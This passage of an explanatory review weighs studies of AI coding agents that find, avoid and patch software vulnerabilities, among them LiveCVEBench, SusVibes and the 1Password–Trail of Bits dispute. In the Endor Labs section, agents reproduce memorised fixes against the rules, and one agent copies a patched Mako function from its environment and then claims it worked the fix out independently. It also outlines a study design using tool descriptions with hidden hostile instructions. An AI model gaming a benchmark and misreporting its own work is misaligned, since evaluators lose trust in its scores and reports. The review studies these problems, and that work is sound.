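This explanation is plausible, but a model's release date is not its training cutoff. GPT-5.1-Codex, one of the models in the Linux study, has a training cutoff of September 2024. Every CVE in LiveCVEBench is newer than that, including the ones that count as "earlier" for this model. Unless OpenAI added more recent material in later training, the cutoff can't explain the model's decline. The later tasks may have involved less familiar projects, in which case the choice of projects caused the decline.

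The later tasks may also have been harder. Across all models, agents repaired 46.6% of command injection flaws, which let attackers run operating-system commands, but only 10.8% of code injection flaws, in which the program runs an attacker's text as part of its own code. If code injection replaced command injection in a fifth of the later tasks, the overall score would fall by about 7 points with no change in the agents' ability.

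Chance could also explain the drop in scores. If a model repairs about a quarter of the flaws and its release date divides the 190 tasks evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between its scores before and after that date is about 12 percentage points either way. Chance could affect many models at once because they all attempted the same tasks, so a difficult batch late in 2025 would have lowered many scores together.

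The same paper also suggests that good working habits can matter more than knowing about particular flaws. Luo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-32B, on records of Claude Opus 4.5 repairing about 1,000 other vulnerabilities. The small model's score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. Before training, it took about 16 steps per task and submitted its repairs untested. Afterwards it took about 58 steps, explored more of the code and ran tests.

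### Why the two results are compatible

A moderate fall in detection would fit both studies, since the Linux intervals are so wide. The tasks also differ in how much familiarity with the code helps.

People have written about the Linux kernel for decades, so the training data of a model with a 2024 cutoff includes a lot about its structure. A flaw disclosed in 2025 is often in code covered by that data, and in the Linux study the fix also showed where the flaw was. In LiveCVEBench, an agent starts from a user's complaint, and the project may not have been in its training data, so familiarity with the repository saves much more searching than in the Linux study.

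If familiarity is the main cause, a flaw's disclosure date matters less than how familiar the model is with the surrounding code. The phpIPAM test described earlier is consistent with this, since almost every model found the new flaw once the review reached the right file.

A company's private code would then be unfamiliar to the model regardless of the code's age, and a later training cutoff wouldn't help. An agent that has just built a comment page is better placed because it can identify the files it created, but it may still miss a flaw in them for the reasons that make self-review difficult.

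Researchers could test whether unfamiliar code is the problem by choosing only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's cutoff, half of them in well-known projects and half in projects that began after the cutoff. If it is, agents should do worse on the newer projects even when the flaws are of the same types.

### Smaller tests on recent flaws

Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, compared older and newer flaws using a specialised detector instead of an agent. One language model writes queries that extract the suspicious parts of a program, and another labels them vulnerable or safe. The newer set contained 57 memory-safety flaws from CVEs published between January and May 2025, each paired with the fixed code.

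The detector's accuracy was 60.0% on this set and 63.4% on an older collection called ReposVul. Its F1 rose slightly, from 61.0% to 61.7%. Lekssays and colleagues interpret these results as robust generalisation to new vulnerabilities.

A detector that is weak on both sets would also produce this result. Half the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would be 50% accurate, and a weak detector's accuracy has little room to fall. On the newer set, the detector caught about 64% of the vulnerable versions but also flagged about 44% of the fixed ones.

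The newer cases may have been unusually easy too. Lekssays and colleagues started with 1,583 CVEs and excluded any that lacked a public link to a fix, were of other types, or had too much code for the model to process. Larger changes are probably harder to judge, so leaving them out could have hidden a fall in detection.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the full source code of four WordPress plugins. Each plugin had one known flaw, disclosed between September 15 and October 27, 2025. Each model received five prompts, ranging from "Find vuln." to detailed instructions, three times per plugin, for a total of 60 attempts per model.

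Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 each found it in 48%, GPT-5.4 in 47%, and two Qwen models in 35% and 37%. Semgrep found none of the four flaws.

These results show that agents can find flaws that are probably newer than their training data, although Neef and colleagues could not be certain of the training cutoffs. The study had no comparison group of older flaws, so it can't show whether the models did worse on newer ones. Some prompts also named the type of flaw. In early trials, some agents found the published reports online, so the researchers told them not to browse.

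Every model missed one of the four flaws in all 90 attempts, a stored cross-site scripting vulnerability in Responsive Lightbox, a plugin for displaying images. The plugin encodes a visitor's text, the standard defence, but then rearranges it in a way that makes it dangerous again. Models that read the relevant lines saw the encoding and concluded that the code was safe. The flaw also depends on a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to pass over it.

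Without that plugin, Opus found the known flaw in 38 of 45 attempts (84%). The one flaw that no model found is one of the oldest and best-known types in web security, so knowledge of newer attacks would probably not have helped. The models needed to trace what happened to the text after the encoding step.

Neef and colleagues argue that the missed flaw is evidence against leaked answers, because it was the first of the four to become public and a model that had read about it would probably have found it. This is weak evidence, since a model can read about a flaw and fail to recall it. Missing that flaw is also little evidence that the model hadn't read about the other three.

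Lu and Lagaisse also used function pairs newer than the language models they tested, and the best model got under 6% of the pairs right. They did not test the models on pairs from before the cutoff, so the score could have been just as low on those.

They do report results on older and newer flaws for LineVul, the specialised detector. After training on BigVul, a collection of older flaws, it had an F1 of 91% on other examples from BigVul and 6.9% on the recent flaws. Age is probably not the main cause of the drop, because such detectors do badly on any collection they didn't train on. LineVul scored 0%, 1.9% and 13.1% on three other collections that also predate the recent flaws.

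### Remembered fixes and leaked answers

An agent can also do well on older cases by reproducing a published fix. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes how often this happened in a benchmark run by Endor Labs, which sells software-security products. The benchmark uses the SusVibes task set to rank coding agents by how often their code works and how often it is also secure. Under its instructions, agents had to rely on their own reasoning about the code and were not allowed to recover an existing fix.

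Endor Labs confirmed 182 violations. In 137 of them (75%), the model appeared to have recalled the published fix from its training data. Some submissions repeated comments hundreds of characters long, word for word. Others included the original programmer's typos, or a CVE number that the task hadn't mentioned. These matches suggest recall because two programmers working independently might write the same one-line fix, but wouldn't make the same typo in a long comment.

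In another six cases, the agent found the answer in its workspace. One task involved a flaw in Mako, a Python library for building web pages. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found a patched copy of Mako installed in the test environment and copied the relevant function character for character. It then claimed that the installed copy confirmed a solution it had worked out independently, but its log contained no earlier draft of that solution.

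The remaining violations apparently involved the project's change history or the web. Most came from two older combinations, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

Endor Labs then corrected the scores:

| Agent and model | Working code, before and after correction | Secure code, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% → 73.7% | 23.5% → 14.5% |
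| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.9% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 20.7% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 78.3% → 75.4% | 16.3% → 14.0% |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.5% → 79.3% | 16.9% → 17.9% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% → 84.9% | 23.5% → 24.0% |

After the correction, GPT-5.5 in Cursor replaced Opus 4.8 in Cursor as the agent with the highest security score, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code lost 9 of its 23.5 points.

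Recalled fixes explain only part of these changes, because Endor Labs also repaired the scoring. The old method counted failed tests without checking which had failed, so it sometimes passed code that had failed the security test and rejected code that had passed it. The repair is why some scores went up. Compagna says the violations mattered more than the new scoring, but does not publish separate figures.

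Endor Labs benefits if customers believe that coding agents write insecure code, and Compagna gives no error rate for the review that identified recalled fixes. The copied comments are still strong evidence that recall happens, but it is less certain how much recall raises scores.

An agent that remembers fixes for older flaws will score lower on flaws newer than its training cutoff, even if its security skills are no worse. If remembered fixes add 9 points to its score on older flaws and nothing on newer ones, its score will fall by 9 points at the cutoff. The Linux study was too small to detect a fall of that size.

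Outside a benchmark, a remembered fix can be useful. If a project includes an old copy of Mako, its users benefit equally whether the agent remembers the repair or works it out. But nobody has published a fix for a flaw in code the agent wrote yesterday, so benchmark points earned from memory don't show how well it can fix that code.

It is difficult to stop models from answering a benchmark from memory. Compagna suggests keeping a program's flaw but renaming its parts and rearranging its files so that models no longer recognise the program. Researchers can also use private code, as in the Airbnb tests, or write new programs with deliberate flaws, as Mandiant did. Very recent CVEs work too, but only until newer models train on them.

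### Attacks of a new type

Nearly all of these tests used new examples of old types of flaw. The Linux and *LLMxCPG* cases were almost entirely memory errors, and the WordPress cases were script injection, SQL injection, command execution and access to files outside the permitted folder. Programmers had understood all these types of flaw for many years before any of the models existed.

LiveCVEBench comes closest to an exception, because about 10% of its tasks involve AI software such as LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. But a new product can have an old type of flaw, and Luo and colleagues do not report separate scores for attack types that became known after a model's cutoff.

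These studies therefore don't test the strongest version of the claim, that agents fail on types of attack first described after their cutoff. That version could still be true despite the good results on the WordPress plugins, and the drop on LiveCVEBench isn't evidence for it.

Tool poisoning would make a good test because its first public description has a clear date, April 1, 2025. Researchers could build several hundred small tool servers. Some would have hostile instructions hidden in their tool descriptions, others would have a long-known flaw such as SQL injection, and the rest would have no vulnerabilities, to catch models that flag everything. Two models without web access would then review every server. One, such as GPT-5, would have a training cutoff before tool poisoning was first described, and the other a cutoff at least a year after.

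The later model would probably be better at everything, so its lead on tool poisoning alone would prove little. Researchers would have to subtract its lead on the older flaws:

effect of the cutoff = later model's lead on tool poisoning − its lead on known types.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Model | Known types found | Tool poisoning found |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cutoff | 80% | 40% |
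| Later cutoff | 85% | 75% |

The later model leads by 35 points on tool poisoning and by 5 on known types, so the estimated effect of the cutoff is 30 points. Detecting an effect that large with 80% probability would take about 60 servers of each kind, and detecting a 10-point effect would take more than 500. The comparison assumes that the later model's developer didn't improve one skill much more than the other for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

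The test should also include requests for advice about connecting to a server, because a model that recognises hostile text may still not warn a programmer about the danger before they connect.

Finally, the researchers could give the earlier model a one-page explanation of tool poisoning and repeat the test. They would also compare its false alarms on the sound servers before and after, in case the page made it suspicious of everything. If its detection rate rose to the later model's level without many more false alarms, missing information was the main problem, and a programmer could solve it with a written skill or a web search. If the page made little difference, the programmer would probably need a newer model or a check that doesn't rely on a model.

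## Whether agents can guide secure development

A programmer may ask an agent to find flaws such as unencoded comments, write code without them, advise on which risks to deal with first, or repair known flaws. Models have become much better at finding flaws, but that skill may not carry over to the other tasks.

### Why finding flaws is a different skill

To find a vulnerability, an agent needs one route by which an attacker can do harm. To write secure code, it has to close every route. Suppose the comment page shows visitors' text in ten places, and the agent encodes it correctly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten places right on only

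0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the pages it builds. An agent that reviewed one of the other pages and found a single mistake would still have done something useful.

Feature requests also tend to describe what the feature should do and leave out what an attacker might try. In *Broken by Default*, models recognised many of the flaws they had just written, and a general instruction to write secure code made little difference.

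Fixing a flaw takes more than locating it. Meta (2025) lists four steps for repairing crashes found by fuzzing (feeding a program many odd inputs): analyse the crash, pinpoint the root cause, change the code and verify the fix. An agent can find the crash but still get the cause wrong or break something that other code relies on. *BountyBench* (2025), a test built on 25 real systems, therefore has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws.

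Advice on priorities depends partly on facts that aren't in the code, such as who uses the program and what data it holds.

### Code that works but isn't secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, the best-known test of whether agents write secure code. "Vibe coding" means describing a goal in ordinary language and accepting the agent's code with little review. Each SusVibes task concerns a real feature that a programmer implemented with a vulnerability and later fixed.

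Zhao and colleagues took each project as it stood just before the fix. An agent deleted the feature and wrote a request for it that didn't mention security. The agent under test then had to rebuild the feature and could run its code as it worked. One set of tests checked whether the feature worked, and another checked for the old vulnerability.

The current version has 186 tasks in Python projects that average about 236,000 lines of code. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, produced the most working code when it ran Claude Sonnet 4. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks but both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. The 2025 version had 200 tasks from 108 projects. Its best functional score was similar, at 61%, and 10.5% of the solutions were both working and secure.

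One task came from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password against the stored record. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version returned immediately, so logins failed faster for these accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. An attacker could time failed logins to work out which usernames were real.

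The agent's function gave the right answer every time, so a functional test would never detect the problem. This probably explains much of the gap between the two scores. An agent that can run its code sees when a feature fails and tries again, but it gets no signal when a correct answer arrives too quickly.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) applies the 200-task version to commercial agents, and its scores account for the recalled fixes described earlier. The last column of the table below shows the secure share divided by the working share.

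| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

Agents' ability to write working code and their ability to write secure code evidently don't have to improve together. Opus 4.6 in Cursor produced far more working code than the older agent, but the share of that code that was secure was no larger. GPT-5.5 in Cursor matched Opus 4.6 on working code and was more than twice as likely to produce a solution that was also secure.

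These scores date from May 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover the strongest current models. Zhao and colleagues, who are mostly at universities, also found the gap, so Endor Labs' commercial interest probably didn't produce it.

SusVibes can't show whether agents write less secure code than people do. Every task asks for a feature that a programmer had implemented with a vulnerability, so those programmers would have scored zero on the security tests. A 24% score also doesn't mean that three-quarters of an agent's ordinary work contains a vulnerability, because most features give fewer opportunities for a serious mistake than the ones in SusVibes.

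*SecureVibeBench* (2026), first released as SecureAgentBench, gives a similar result for C and C++. Its 105 tasks, drawn from 41 projects, put agents in the situations where programmers originally introduced real vulnerabilities. The best of the five agents tested wrote code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of the tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents would probably score higher.

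### Naming the flaw in advance

Zhao and colleagues tested whether security warnings stop agents from writing insecure code, using SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The ordinary instructions already included a general reminder about security. In one variant, the agent first chose the relevant types of weakness from a list, then wrote the code with those in mind. In another, the researchers told it exactly which type to avoid.

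| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent names the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Naming the right weakness for the agent raised the number of secure solutions from about 22 to 28 of the 186, a difference that may be due to chance. Even with this hint, the agent left the flaw in nearly three-quarters of its working solutions.

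The warnings made some insecure solutions secure, but they also caused the agent to break features it had previously built correctly, perhaps because it concentrated on security and overlooked other requirements. Yan and colleagues had much better results when GPT-4o listed the risks of short, self-contained tasks, but less success on longer ones. A warning seems easier to heed in a single function than in a large project, where the agent also has to work out which lines the warning applies to.

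These results come from one 2025 model. A current model might use the same hint better, and the test would be easy to repeat.

### Rules that aren't in the code

Two security companies have examined what agents build when the tasks aren't chosen for their past vulnerabilities. DryRun, which sells code review software, found at least one flaw in 26 of 30 pull requests. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and it depends on how minor a flaw DryRun counted. Theori, which sells security testing, confirmed 434 of 8,827 detections in 28 applications, which is about 5% of the detections, or roughly 15 flaws per application. Both companies benefit when buyers think agents' code needs checking, but Theori's results also show that a scanner's raw count can greatly overstate the number of confirmed flaws.

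The kinds of flaw in agents' code seem to be changing. Textbook injection flaws, such as putting a visitor's text straight into a database command, have become rare, but agents still omit rate limits, access checks and business rules.

A likely reason is that the defence against injection is nearly always the same. A programmer building a comment page should encode visitors' text whether the page is for a school, a bank or a newspaper. A model can learn that rule from public code, and many modern frameworks apply it automatically.

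The owner of a site has to decide how many times a visitor may try to log in each minute, whether a moderator may delete an administrator's comments, and whether a customer can use the same discount twice, because there is no general rule for these. If the decision isn't in the request or the code, the agent can only guess, and the feature will work in an ordinary test whether the guess is right or wrong.

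The Airbnb results fit this explanation, since all three models tested consistently missed errors in business rules and attacks that exhaust a server's resources. SusVibes adds some support. On access-control tasks, none of Claude Sonnet 4's working solutions in data science or AI projects was secure, compared with a third in developer tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite pattern, with some secure solutions in data science and AI but none in developer tools. The percentages imply only a few tasks in each group, so they are weak evidence about any one model.

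The explanation doesn't cover every case. The agent that wrote Django's password check could have seen why the timing mattered without knowing anything about the site's owner. Textbook cases of injection have declined, but the problem isn't solved, as the missed script injection in the Responsive Lightbox plugin showed.

Still, the explanation suggests a practical remedy for some flaws. A programmer can write down who may do what, how often, and with whose data, and give the agent those rules along with the request. The agent can also run tests based on the rules, such as checking that a moderator can't delete an administrator's comment. These tests turn security requirements into ordinary functional ones, which agents are much better at meeting.

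### Advice on risks and priorities

Security teams often list what could go wrong with a system before building it, a practice known as threat modelling. They ask what an attacker would want, where the attacker could get in and what would stop them.

The SusVibes variant in which the agent named the risks first was a small test of this skill. The agent chose an average of 7.2 weakness types per task, though usually only one was correct. Its list included 66.7% of the correct types when its working code was secure and 56.1% when that code was insecure.

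Choosing seven types at random from the 79 in the test would find the right one about 9% of the time, so the agent had a good idea of the dangers. But only about one in ten of its warnings matched the flaw the programmers had introduced. Some of the others may have been real risks that the programmers happened to avoid, so the list was probably more useful than that figure suggests. Still, a programmer who relied on it would often have been unprepared for the flaw that mattered.

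Having a list of risks doesn't settle which to deal with first. One common way to compare them is

expected harm = probability of an attack × damage if it succeeds.

The code gives limited information about how likely a flaw is to be exploited or how much harm that would do. The advisory for Open WebUI's prompt flaw rates it high severity, but the flaw doesn't arise on installations where the rich-text setting is off. On a server where every user is also an administrator, an attacker would gain little from it. An agent that knows only the advisory will recommend an urgent fix in both cases.

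Models often overrated severity in Echo's comparison and in the manual check of Mythos's findings. They were judging flaws they had found themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about how well agents would rank a company's whole list of risks. Agents' advice about libraries may also be out of date.

An agent's ranking of vulnerabilities can be a reasonable draft if the agent states the facts it assumed. A programmer can correct "this server is open to the internet" in a few seconds, but has nothing to check if the agent only writes "critical".

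### When working code looks safe

Agents could also make programmers too confident. A programmer who asks for a comment page and sees comments appear has evidence that the page works, but not that it is secure. When GPT-5.5 in Cursor produced working code in Endor Labs' test, the code was insecure about 72% of the time.

Surveys cited by Zhao and colleagues suggest that many people are in this position. In one, about 75% of respondents used vibe coding, and 90% of those were satisfied. Another found that programmers with less than a year's experience were much more likely to be optimistic about it. They may be the least able to spot a missing access check.

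Satisfaction isn't the same as overconfidence, since someone can be happy with a prototype that they know is insecure. A direct measure would ask programmers how secure their code was and then test it:

overconfidence = share of code they believe is secure − share that is secure.

Researchers would need to compare programmers working with and without agents on the same tasks, because people overestimate the security of their own code too. The comparison could also test whether an agent's advice makes security worse, since a list of seven risks may seem complete even when it omits the most important one.

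### Repairs that pass every automatic check

Repair looks easier for an agent, because the flaw is known and a test can check the fix. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) shows how misleading such a test can be. The team, based at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The crashes were real, but the organisers had planted the vulnerabilities in 24 open-source projects.

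Each agent received the project, an input that crashed it and a record of the crash. Software then checked whether the agent's patch compiled, passed the project's existing tests and stopped the crash. If a check failed, the agent saw the error and could try again, up to three attempts in all. Afterwards the researchers read all 630 patches.

The best combinations of agent and model fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly (71%), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57%). Claude Code with an older model fixed 33 in 2025. Even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest. At the 20% rate, an agent with 45 correct patches would have had about 56 that passed every check.

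The 145 wrong patches had several kinds of fault, and some had more than one:

| Fault | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct check, then an early exit that skipped later steps |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | A bigger block of memory instead of a corrected size calculation |
| Added too weak a check | 28 | A limit that still allowed huge memory requests |
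| Relied on the wrong function or data | 15 | Trusting a length that the attacker supplies |
| Chose the wrong protection | 15 | Allowing some lookups when the correct fix disables them all |

Reviewers disagreed about another four. The patches in the largest group would have passed any security test because they removed the flaw, but they damaged something else.

The team also had several agents write patches for the same flaw, then had another agent choose among those that passed the checks. The chosen patches were usually at least as good as the best single agent's, and using more than three candidates brought little reliable gain. Comparing patches side by side may make a clumsy one easier to recognise.

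Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between agents mean little. It publishes patching tools of this kind itself, but it reviewed every patch by hand, which makes its results more reliable than most.

### The dispute over 1Password's study

Agents did much worse in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026), a study from the security software company 1Password. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message system ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. The researchers also chose flaws whose fixes affected several files, functions or paths through the code.

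They varied the instructions and the conditions under which the agents worked:

2 models × 6 flaws × 3 sets of conditions × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches.

The researchers removed 400 attempts in which the agent had apparently looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080. The two models graded the patches in new conversations, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
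|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The company had expected a success rate above 67%. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 31% of patches were clean, meaning they fell into the first group, when the agents received only correct guidance, compared with 15% when they received incorrect guidance.

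More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, an attacker could send text that the program evaluated as a command. Both models often neutralized certain characters in the text before it reached the evaluator. A sound fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so it no longer matters which characters the attacker sends. Only 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly, according to 1Password.

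Trail of Bits (2026), the security firm that runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, argued on September 15 that the 26% is misleading, mainly because of how 1Password chose the cases and instructions. Two of the nine prompts, which supplied 22% of the data, told the agents to apply the wrong fix. Trials in which agents couldn't build or run the code supplied 36% of the data, including some trials that used those two prompts. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest.

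The objections are fair, but the published figures limit how much the first two can explain. If 15% of patches from the wrong-fix prompts were clean, excluding them would raise the average share of clean patches from 26% to about 29%. Even if none of the patches from the no-testing trials were clean, excluding them would raise the average only to about 41%.

The choice of flaws probably matters more. The clean rate ranged from 3% for one flaw to 60% for another, so six different flaws could have given a very different average. The study is therefore good evidence that agents struggle with complex repairs, but it doesn't reliably show how often they fail in general. Wheeler points out in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide that many news summaries left out the study's disclosure that it had selected complex cases.

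The grading is a more serious weakness. In a sample that people checked, a model's grades for its own patches matched the human grades exactly in only 65.9% of cases. The two models graded 36.8% of the patches differently.

Some of these grading errors made the agents look better than they were. The official Linux fix contained a mistake that 248 of the agents' patches repeated, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them. In Chrome, the graders passed many patches that still left a memory error. Other errors counted against the agents. In ActiveMQ, 8% of the verdicts treated an intended change as damage. It isn't clear whether better grading would raise or lower the 26%.

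### Why blocking one exploit is a lower bar

Trail of Bits also reanalysed 1Password's data, keeping only trials in which the agents could run code and were not told to apply the wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied.

The 86% and the 26% measure different things. An exploit is one input that takes advantage of a flaw. Let *e* be that input, *E* all the inputs that would work against the unrepaired program, and *N* all legitimate inputs. The tests then are:

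| Standard | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Exploit blocked | *e* no longer works |
| Flaw removed | nothing in *E* works |
| Clean repair | nothing in *E* works, no new flaw appears, and everything in *N* behaves as intended |

A patch for Open WebUI could delete image elements from saved prompts. That would stop an attack that runs code when an image fails to load, but the attacker could use another kind of element. A patch that blocked all prompts would stop every attack but make the feature useless.

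Trail of Bits says that blocking the exploit doesn't prove that a repair is complete. About 1,580 of the 6,080 patches counted as clean. Even if all of them were among the 3,067 that Trail of Bits kept, only about 52% of that group would be clean, while 86% blocked the exploit. So if the study's grades are roughly right, at least a third of the group blocked the exploit but failed in some other way.

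The instructions contributed to this. Agents that had the exploit were told to stop once their patch blocked it, and the graders then looked for other ways to exploit the flaw. That was a harsh test of what agents can do, but a programmer who says "make this attack stop working" gives the same instruction.

1Password and Trail of Bits both have something at stake. The study was the first project of 1Password's new research group, and a striking result brings attention. The paper criticised two patches associated with Patch the Planet, one of which an agent wrote under a Trail of Bits engineer. Trail of Bits agrees that the criticism of its patch was correct. 1Password has since said that the constraints it set may have limited what the agents could produce, and it updated the paper on October 26.

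Results on PatchBench, a third test, fall between the two headline figures. According to Wheeler, PatchBench guards against agents using remembered fixes and checks that each patch removes the flaw itself without harming the program. Agents succeeded on roughly half of the C and C++ tasks. The best agent solved 59%, and no agent solved 67 of the 213 tasks. Together with Team Atlanta's 57–71%, these results suggest agents correctly repair somewhat more than half of ordinary flaws and far fewer of the complex ones.

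### How often people get repairs wrong

Trail of Bits has unusually good records of how well human developers fix vulnerabilities because it checks its clients' fixes after each security assessment. Between 2024 and 2026, developers submitted first fixes for 2,265 vulnerabilities. In 283 cases (12.5%), the fix didn't fully resolve the problem. These developers maintained the software, had a detailed report and knew that an expert would check their work.

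The 12.5% and 1Password's 74% are not comparable enough to show that people are six times as reliable. 1Password picked six hard flaws, while the clients had an ordinary mixture. The human figure also measures only whether the fix resolved the reported issue, and clients sometimes corrected a mistake before the formal check. Some of the developers may also have used agents.

An agent and the maintainer of freenginx, a web server, wrote separate fixes for the same vulnerability. An embedded Perl program could destroy a piece of code before the server had finished with it, and both fixes kept that code available for longer. Both also overlooked the same cleanup step. If a request timed out, the server made the request unusable before releasing the code, which could then try to use the request and crash the server. The maintainer closed all three vulnerable routes, but the agent left one open.

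Across Patch the Planet, where experts supervised the agents, maintainers had decided on 186 pull requests by September 14. They merged 126. In 91 of those, they accepted the security fix as first proposed, and in another 33 they revised it. They closed the other 60, mostly because other work had overtaken them or they didn't suit the project, and rejected only four of these on technical grounds.

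So about half of the decided pull requests were merged with their security fix unchanged, after engineers had directed and checked the agents' work. Trail of Bits then examined about 33,500 later changes to the projects for signs of damage. It found at least ten functional bugs that its patches had caused, along with five other problems, but no exploitable vulnerability. The firm was checking its own work, though it published failures as well as successes.

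### What to ask of a repair

Generating patches is cheap. In 1Password's study, an attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic checks. If 26% of patches are clean, a programmer would need about four attempts to get a clean one, at a cost of roughly $10. The hardest of the six flaws, for which only 3% of patches were clean, would take about 33 attempts and cost less than $100.

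Working out which patch is clean takes the most time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. If so, an agent saves little time on such flaws. It saves much more on simple ones, where the reviewer can quickly see that the patch adds the missing encoding step.

The OpenSSF guide makes a similar distinction. Wheeler recommends agents especially for fixes to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has told them what to fix. He compares them to junior developers, who can write a lot of straightforward code but don't know the local context. He advises planning for fixes that cover only a special case, introduce another vulnerability or interfere with normal operation, and verifying every fix. He adds that this describes models as of 2026 and may change.

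In comments to 1Password, Anthropic recommended running patches to verify them, not just reading them, and leaving the final decision to experts. Trail of Bits has published instructions for agents running such checks. The agent first writes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, since a test that passes on both doesn't show that the patch fixed the flaw. It then has to reach the same flaw by at least one other route, such as a different part of the program that calls the faulty function. It also compares the old and new code on behaviour that should have stayed the same, and treats a failed build as inconclusive, not as a reproduction of the flaw.

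These steps address the faults that Team Atlanta found most often, but Trail of Bits hasn't published a measurement of how many bad patches the steps catch. The agent also chooses the second route itself, so it may miss the same route it missed when writing the patch. If the patch is for the comment page, the programmer could point out a route the agent doesn't know about, such as the email the site sends its moderators with each new comment.
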